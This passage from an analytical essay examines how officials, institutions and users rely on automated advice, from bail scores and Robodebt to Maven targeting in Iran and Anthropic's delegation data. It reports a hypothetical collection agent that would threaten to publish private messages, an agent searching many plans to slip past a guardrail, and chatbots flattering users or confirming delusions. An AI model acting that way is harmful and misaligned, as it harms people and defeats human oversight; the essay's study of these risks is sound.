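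That is far more agreement than in the American courts, but a raw agreement rate does not show what officers would have decided alone, and nobody randomly withheld the calculated level to find out. Officers also supply the questionnaire answers from which the program calculates the level, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have expressed that view there. Even so, a woman whom the program wrongly rates as low risk depends on the officer to notice, and with 95% agreement, officers rarely change the rating.

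Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled faulty scores better. When someone calls to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a program has used county records to give the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home later. The county investigates reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves a screener's decision not to.

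For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown. The program influenced the screeners' decisions overall, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This is an exception to the experiments in which people could barely tell good advice from bad. The screeners probably did better because they had heard the caller's account, which the program did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves.

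Their departures also affected racial gaps. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the program alone, compared with 9% under the screeners' decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' departures worked against Black defendants. Human discretion evidently does not always correct a biased score.

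Officials find it much harder to correct a score that works as designed but predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped a US hospital choose patients for extra care. The program predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients the program selected automatically, removing this disparity would have raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

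In a reply quoted by Albright, the program's maker said the score was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients. That was true, and doctors made the final choice, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the gap. An Allegheny screener could notice that a score did not fit the family she had just heard about, but a doctor looking at one patient had no comparable clue, because each prediction of cost could be accurate and the bias appeared only when someone compared thousands of patients.

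### Whether the official still decides

In these evaluations, officials did not generally do whatever a score recommended. Judges in all three states had the legal power to disagree and often used it, and most of the scores changed decisions less than their designers had hoped. The claim that "the human remains the decider" is true of these courts if it means that a person can reject the advice and regularly does.

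But officials can be free to decide each case while someone else's choice changes the overall pattern. Before the Kentucky law, judges released about a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that to match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14, and the rate of lenient decisions rose by half. Judges never heard this number, and each could truthfully say that she had made up her own mind about the defendant on the phone call, but the legislature's choice had changed what happened to thousands of people.

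Whether officials use their freedom seems to depend partly on how easily the rules let them disagree. Judges in Virginia could ignore lenient recommendations without consequence, and they ignored most of them. The Spanish police could not reduce a risk level. But rules cannot fully explain the results, since Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour when the only requirement was a few words on the phone, and Allegheny's screeners resisted wrong scores despite a stricter rule. Fear of blame, sympathy for a particular group and the availability of other information all played a part, and no study varied these separately.

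Fear of blame also complicates the idea that responsibility rests wholly with the user. A judge who releases someone because the recommendation will protect her from criticism is still legally responsible for the decision, but she has used the score to share that responsibility. This can have good results, such as freeing a person who posed little danger. It could equally lead an official to detain someone she would otherwise have released, because a high score would make leniency hard to defend.

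Most of these systems are old and simple. Virginia's risk score dates from 2002, and Kentucky judges in 2011 heard each defendant's risk rating over the phone as one of three words. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer, so the weak influence of a checklist is little evidence of how far a modern assistant would sway a judge.

Agencies could learn more from their own records. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommended clearer procedures for overriding the score and regular monitoring of how overrides affect decisions. A log of overrides would show when officials disagreed with the score, but not how often they would have made the same decision without it. To measure that, an agency would have to keep withholding the score in some cases. Dane County stopped doing so when its trial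 ended, and officials there have had the score in every assessed case since January 2020 (MDRC, 2023).

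## Case reports of institutions that acted on automated advice

The court studies measured how much a score changed decisions, but they reveal little about how an organisation turns a recommendation into action. Inquiries into disasters can show this, because investigators read internal documents and question officials about what they knew. They can't show what would have happened without the system, or how often such failures happen, because parliaments rarely investigate offices that handled their warnings sensibly.

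To judge who was responsible, it helps to know who could refuse the advice, how much time they had, what they could check, and who was held to account afterwards.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A branch of the tax authority paid it, checked claims and recovered overpayments. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. These parents lost the benefit without learning why and had to repay what they had already received. A parliamentary report quoted in The Independent found that "an administrative error" without bad intent could trigger a fraud investigation.

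In 2013 the agency also began using a risk model trained on past claims to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong. The model only selected files, and an official reviewed each one by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded in 2020 that using this information was discriminatory, and that it was unnecessary because the agency had less intrusive options. The agency's managers did not approve a privacy assessment of the model until March 2021.

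Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed files with high scores received no explanation of the scores. They could examine a family's papers, but could not tell whether a suspicious payment or the applicant's nationality had raised the score. A reviewer who knows only that a file is "high risk" may read a missing signature as a sign of fraud. This would be a form of automation bias, though nobody tested these officials for it.

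As a result, some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care. Many other parents were still waiting for effective compensation.

The size of the demands came from how officials and judges applied the law, not from the model. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule the agency applied, they had to return the whole €9,000. Because they could account for 98% of the costs, a proportional rule would have let them keep 98% of the benefit and return €180. The country's highest administrative court accepted the harsher rule until October 2019.

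Many families also came under suspicion independently of the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families who had used the same agency.

*‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (Dutch News, 2020) reports that the first parliamentary inquiry found ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges were all partly to blame. A later inquiry into fraud policy more generally concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

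It is hard to say how many of the ruined families the model had selected. The model probably exposed non-Dutch applicants to more checks, which was unfair regardless of the outcome, but the policy made failing a check ruinous. Under the proportional rule, the same biased model would have led to extra paperwork and mostly small repayments.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning but harmed hundreds of thousands of people. It was meant to find people on welfare who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided a yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

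Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The program would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It would treat that amount as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, and would calculate a debt for payments she had been entitled to. The division is correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount all year is false.

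Until Robodebt, officials usually looked for evidence of actual earnings before demanding money. The scheme left this to the people who received its letters. They had about three weeks to respond, sometimes about jobs they had left years earlier, and if they did not, the program could use their averaged income. It could therefore produce a debt that no official had examined, which gave it something close to executive autonomy.

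Australian government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging, the method Robodebt later used to calculate debts, was not a lawful basis for a debt. The government gave up the method in November 2019 and the next year promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt suggests that the Dutch state could have done much the same harm with a simple checklist, but it does not show that machine learning makes no difference. Anyone who had worked for only part of a year could find Robodebt's mistake by checking the arithmetic, and many did, although the government was slow to listen. A Dutch parent could not have discovered by checking arithmetic that her nationality had counted against her in a model.

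### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. It can recommend targets and suggest how much force to use, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

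On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong, although the US government has not directly accepted responsibility. Two US officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that a military investigation had preliminarily reached the same conclusion. The Associated Press also concluded that at least one US missile had struck the school. In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missile was aimed at the building itself, not at a nearby military compound. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime,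 and that the White House rejected their report. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation's findings by 26 November 2026.

Accounts of why the school became a target come mostly from unnamed officials. Just Security explains that the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported that the school was on a US target list, probably because of an intelligence error. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, US intelligence had once classified the school building as a naval facility. An analyst wrote a note in 2019 saying that the site had changed, but the strike's planners never saw it, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

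If this account is right, a careful reviewer might still have approved the strike. A reviewer who checked a recommendation against the official target record would have found that they matched, because both relied on the same old information. A recent satellite image or the analyst's note might have revealed the mistake, but what the reviewers looked at is not publicly known.

AI's role is much less certain. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Former military officials told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) likewise groups Minab with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. No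 published evidence establishes whether Maven recommended the school or planners had already chosen it.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In the BBC interview, Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British and European business, called Maven a "support tool" and said that a human always makes the final decision. Asked whether commanders short of time might have their officers rubber-stamp its output, he said that was a question for the military.

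Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the model did not draw up target lists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude played in the Minab strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that he also said this kind of use did not break the company's rules, because a human makes the final decision.

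Both companies may be right about that, but we still don't know whether the person who approved the strike had a fair chance of noticing the error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. The first day's pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, fits his account but does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have examined many targets before the war began.

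Feldstein also said that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help protect civilians, and so don't get them. If that is true of Maven, it is a better reason than the strike to call the software value-laden, because one outdated record could have caused the strike.

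### Whether responsibility rests wholly with the user

The four facts differ a good deal between the cases:

| | Dutch benefits | Robodebt | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | The official reviewing the file | Often no official, before the program calculated a debt | The officers who approved the strike |
| Time available | Probably weeks, as parents had to send in documents | About three weeks for the recipient to reply | Unknown |
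| What they could check | The family's papers, but not the reasons for the score | Old payslips or bank records, if the recipient still had them | Unknown, but the 2019 note apparently never reached the planners |
| Whom anyone held responsible | The cabinet, which resigned in January 2021 | The government, which repaid the money, and 12 officials found in 2024 to have broken the public service's code of conduct | Nobody publicly, as of late November 2026 |

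The claim that responsibility rests wholly with the user fits these cases badly if "the user" means the individual who receives the advice. A Dutch reviewer deserves some blame for treating a trivial mistake as fraud, but she did not choose the repayment rule or decide to hide the reasons for a score. With Robodebt, often no individual received the advice at all. An officer who approved the Minab strike may have been unable to see the analyst's note. If so, it would be unfair to blame him for missing a warning that his own organisation had kept from him.

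The claim is much stronger if "the user" means the institution. The Dutch state chose the rule, the model and the information its reviewers received. The Pentagon decides how quickly its officers work, which databases they can search and how many people check for civilians. It had scaled back its civilian protection office before the strike, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is an obligation of the armed forces, not their software. Mosley also spoke of the responsibility of "the military organisation", so Palantir and some of the Pentagon's critics agree on this point.

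Even the institutional version may assign too little blame to a system's makers. The Dutch and Australian cases cannot test this because the government was responsible for both the system and its use. At Minab, those responsibilities were separate. If Maven had displayed a ten-year-old record and a week-old one in the same way, and Palantir had known that officers would treat them alike, the company would deserve part of the blame even though a human made the final decision. The case against Palantir would be much weaker if Maven had clearly shown the record's age and an officer had ignored it, or if planners had chosen the school without Maven. Public evidence does not establish which of these happened.

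Pitt worried that people would blame machines to excuse themselves. These cases suggest that an organisation can also blame the last person in the process and so excuse everyone who arranged it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is sensible, but an analyst can question a recommendation only if the organisation gives her the relevant records, enough time to read them and the authority to stop a strike.

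## Usage records and surveys on how much people hand over

An analyst who questions every recommendation slows down the work, so an organisation that competes on speed has a reason to give her less time or to let the system act without her. If that pressure is strong enough, even systems that work well as advisers will end up acting on their own.

### The prediction that tools will become agents

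In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued in reply to Karnofsky that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because they are more useful and learn better.

The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one can speed up a process by improving part of it. Suppose people's work takes up a share h of the time a job needs, and an AI system does everything else s times faster than before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

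1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/h. In Gwern's example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast. The pressure to cut human checking also grows as the AI improves. If writing a reply to a customer takes nine minutes and checking it takes one, a program that writes instantly makes the job ten times faster. After that, only the check takes any time, so the firm can go faster only by shortening or dropping it.

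Keeping people involved may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

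The argument about learning is that an agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Gwern adds that an agent can match a tool by choosing to only communicate, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

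This second argument is less relevant to whether a system that gives advice will continue to do only that. Many of Gwern's examples of action, such as concentrating on one part of an image, happen inside a computation or during training. A system could do all of that and still only give a person an answer. The economic argument applies directly to executive autonomy, although Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents.

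### Replies to Gwern

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a LessWrong post by Steve, defended AI that only answers questions, assuming that someone can build a safe and honest version. If it proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one or a safe agent. Steve also argued that somebody will always be tempted to build a more powerful but less safe design, so society has to agree to stop somewhere, and could stop at systems that answer questions.

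Such an agreement might also be easier to enforce. A rule that advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check compliance. A rule limiting how much an agent may affect the world would be vaguer. A rogue employee might also find it easier to remove an agent's restrictions than to turn a question-answering system into an agent.

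Steve expressed low confidence in the post and added in 2022 that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Its main arguments don't contradict Gwern's prediction, since Steve accepts that agents have a competitive advantage and proposes that people agree not to use it. One commenter doubted that they would, because a company that had gained from every previous upgrade would insist that the next one was harmless too. The commenter also thought that keeping people technically in the loop might make little practical difference. Another asked whether a voice assistant would become an agent if it could phone a hospital on request. Steve said yes, so even a small and obviously useful feature could violate such an agreement.

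### Whole tasks and shared tasks

If Gwern is right, people should hand over more as systems improve. Anthropic's data on conversations with its assistant Claude offer one test. The company classifies a conversation as *directive* if the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It counts these conversations as automated, along with those in which the user mainly passes back feedback. Conversations in which the user works on the task with Claude, checks work or learns something count as augmented. Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for its chat service, Claude.ai:

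| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automated | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmented | 56% | 47% | 52% |

The augmented share then rose slightly, to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. People handed over whole tasks much more often during the first eight months, and then about half of that increase was reversed. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, and suggests that new features, such as memory between conversations, led people to work more closely with Claude in the autumn.

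The tasks that people delegate most may also have moved to other products. Suppose that 39 of every 100 conversations are directive and ten of those move from the chat service to a coding agent. The directive share of the remaining conversations is then 29 out of 90, or 32%, which matches the November figure even though nobody has become less willing to delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding work moving from chat to the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. But the return to augmented use in November happened across many kinds of work, so this move probably doesn't explain all of it.

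Automated use still dominated on the developers' interface in November, but its share had fallen sharply by February. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. The coding agent Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, so these figures can change even if people hand over the same amount of work.

The product seems to affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared work in Claude Code with similar work in the company's chat service and in Cowork, another of its products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same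 tasks. A gap remained when the same model did the work. The result fits Tollon's point about the influence of design, though people who choose a coding agent may simply like delegating.

More experienced users sometimes delegate less. In the March data, people who had joined at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions than newer users and worked through drafts with Claude more often. Anthropic warns that early users differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have left.

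The series measures how much people take part in producing an output. Its categories don't show whether someone delegated in the sense of accepting the output as the decision, and they give little indication of how carefully people judge it. A lawyer who asks for a translation in one prompt may check every line, while a student may go through 13 drafts of an essay without checking a single fact.

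### Approving each step

Claude Code gives a more direct measure of how people hand over control. By default, the user must approve each action, so it works much like an advisory system whose advice is a command to run. If the user turns on automatic approval, it has executive autonomy.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study gives a share of over 40% for people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times. Interruptions also became more frequent with experience, rising from 5% to about 9%.

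The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users were still paying attention. They also had more reason to interrupt, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking commands in advance to watching for trouble. This works well if a mistake is visible and easy to undo, but less well for an action such as sending an email, which is complete before anyone can step in.

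The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic's researchers think existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting as they get to know the product. A different default might have produced quite different figures, as it did with British pensions.

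Agents at Anthropic produce more than its staff can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person.

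This is the bottleneck Gwern predicted, though at a company that sells agents and has organised its work around them. Its employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and they now supervise much of the work without reading all of it. Other companies may be heading the same way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

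### Handing over beliefs, judgements and actions

People can also hand over a decision to a system that only prints text. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly rated the potential for such harm:

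| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly leaves some important decisions to Claude | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude, in several areas of life |

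Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had actually happened, such as regret or a real-world step based on a false belief. These signs appeared for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but in none for value judgements.

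These small shares amount to many conversations when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

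In one group of conversations, people asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the words, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying, and the users seemed to send the messages with little or no change. Claude could not send anything itself, but this was still delegation because what it wrote became what the user did. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

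The researchers studied change over time using conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but people may also have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback. These conversations are not a random sample, so the trend is weaker evidence than the December rates.

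Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattering advice, and raises the same concern about training models on users' ratings. Some people may also like having someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

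They also exclude the loss of a skill on its own. By their definition, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters. A loss counts only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. This avoids treating every convenience as a harm, but it means the low rates are no evidence against deskilling.

The rates depend on how well AI models classified the conversations. One Claude model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, keeping almost 90% of those with moderate or severe ratings. A stronger Claude model then rated the remaining conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. It could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones, which matters because severe cases are so rare. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe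 for beliefs, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate. The rates probably also miss some cases, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. Of the 2,601 answers, 16% were none of the task, 18% a little, 26% a moderate amount, 26% a lot and 15% the entire task.

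Respondents wanted AI to do the whole task in 25% of answers about communication, but only 10% of those about mental health and emotional support. In 32% of the answers about mental health and emotional support, they wanted it to do nothing. On average, they trusted a human worker or a human-AI team more than an AI agent alone. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more, even after adjustment for how much they trusted it. Using AI may lead people to delegate more, or people who like delegating may have tried AI sooner.

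Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many participants wanted AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say. One wanted help with scheduling but asked the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision, while 48% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself. These figures don't show that most people insist on the final say, though many may have taken their own approval for granted, since the question only asked how they wanted the AI to do the task.

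People's wish to be involved seems stronger at work. Wheeler and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which most American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

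These wishes only partly match what people do. The large amount of collaborative work on Claude.ai fits the preference for partnership, and even experienced Claude Code users probably kept automatic approval off in more than half of their sessions. But users checked less as they gained experience. Personal matters look like the clearest mismatch, because people were most reluctant to delegate emotional support, while Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential harm in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. However, those conversations could come from a minority who feel differently, and only 8% of them were rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm.

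Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison by linking survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Over half hoped for an economy in which people work with AI on things that feel meaningful, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. People who delegated more reported learning from AI about as often as others did, and were more likely to think it had made their skills more valuable. These are self-assessments, and Anthropic accepts that they don't rule out a loss of skill. To find out whether people hand over more than they want to, researchers would have to ask which decisions people want to keep, then check whether they kept them.

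Outsiders can't easily study how much people hand over to AI, because companies hold the records. Nearly all the usage figures here come from Anthropic, which chooses what to publish and sells both the assistant and the agent. Privacy is a good reason not to release people's conversations, but without them other researchers can't check how Claude classified them. The records also don't show what users did afterwards. If a transcript ends with a finished letter to a landlord, the user may have rewritten it, sent it unread or thrown it away.

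### How a predictor becomes an agent

A developer can turn a system that only predicts into an agent by writing a program around it. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. That last step is what separates an agent from a tool in Karnofsky's distinction. The program then repeats the process in the new situation.

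Suppose a business uses such a program to collect an unpaid invoice, and the predictor gives these answers:

| Possible action | Chance that the customer pays | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 40% | 0.01% |
| Offer a small discount | 55% | 0.01% |
| Threaten to publish the customer's private messages | 80% | 30% |

A program that only maximises the chance of payment would make the threat. If it first rejected any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, it would offer the discount. In either case, the predictor can be completely honest and have no preference about the invoice, because the developer put the goal and the limit in the surrounding program.

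Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, and colleagues state that their safety guarantees for LawZero's predictor don't rule out using it as part of an agent. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described plans to build such an agent. LawZero would first use the predictor as a guardrail to check actions proposed by other companies' agents. It would then use the same principles to design an "agentic Scientist AI", which would choose its actions by estimating how likely they were to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

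The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that critics had seen the ease of this conversion as a weakness of the original plan. Bengio replied that the agent could keep the predictor's safety properties, but that this requires care, because an agent searches for actions that the guardrail will approve. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. Someone who asks about a single harmful plan has a 99.9% chance of a correct warning. If the errors are independent, a program that tries 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one approved.

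Bengio's main remedy is to train the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm together, in the same neural network, so that training doesn't push the first to exploit the second's mistakes. The system would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is and could reject actions when its confidence was too low. He expects similar mathematics to give guarantees for the agent, but the July 2026 paper covers only the predictor. The guarantees would not stop someone from removing the guardrail. He also said that training a competitive agent would cost more than LawZero could afford alone.

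Bengio said the apparent change of plan was partly due to how he had presented the idea, but also that the world is "demanding and building" agents. He therefore partly agrees with Gwern about the pressure to build them. He hopes to redirect that pressure by offering companies a safer agent that is as capable as its rivals, which he thinks most companies would choose if the cost were similar.

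## Whether the risks go beyond those of ordinary technology

Cars changed where people could live, and towns built around them are hard to walk around. Writing let people stop memorising long texts. On Klenk's account neither technology is neutral, because each makes some actions more likely than others. Yet societies manage the dangers of cars with driving tests, safety standards, insurance and speed limits. Someone can therefore accept that a bail score or a flattering chatbot makes some outcomes more likely and still think its risks are ordinary. Anyone who disagrees would have to identify something that only advisory AI does, or something it does on such a scale that the usual controls stop working.

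### Satellite navigation as a baseline

Satellite navigation is a useful comparison because it also gives advice that people are free to ignore, and Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. In one task, the drivers explored a virtual maze of 12 paths surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and mountains. They saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. Drivers who had learned where an object lay in relation to the landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids would often go wrong.

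People with more lifetime GPS use did somewhat worse in the first round after the paths changed (correlation −0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.01), but this accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. In a second maze, heavier users also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. The map-drawing scores of those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to fall more (−0.52, −0.79 to −0.21). These drivers also did worse in the second round after the paths changed, but not in the two rounds combined.

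Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower than other people did. This is a weak check, since the self-ratings were a poor guide to performance. People who thought they had a good sense of direction did slightly worse after the paths changed. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older drivers who depended more on GPS were less confident in finding their way, but did not navigate worse when tested. These drivers may have developed their skills before GPS was common.

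Even if GPS weakens spatial memory, few people would call its risks extraordinary. A driver whose phone dies may get lost. A doctor who loses a skill could do far more harm, but a hospital can test how its doctors perform without AI, much as airlines test pilots. Deskilling alone therefore gives little reason to put advisory AI in a separate class from ordinary technology. Critics have proposed five other differences.

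### Advice too complex to check

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, doubted that users of a much more capable system could spot its errors the way a driver can usually see when GPS is sending her down a closed road. Karnofsky had sketched a program that ends by reporting the best action to the user, and Yudkowsky objected that this last step is far from trivial. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might be unable to check whether the protein would fold as promised, and users would end up trusting one answer after another without verifying it.

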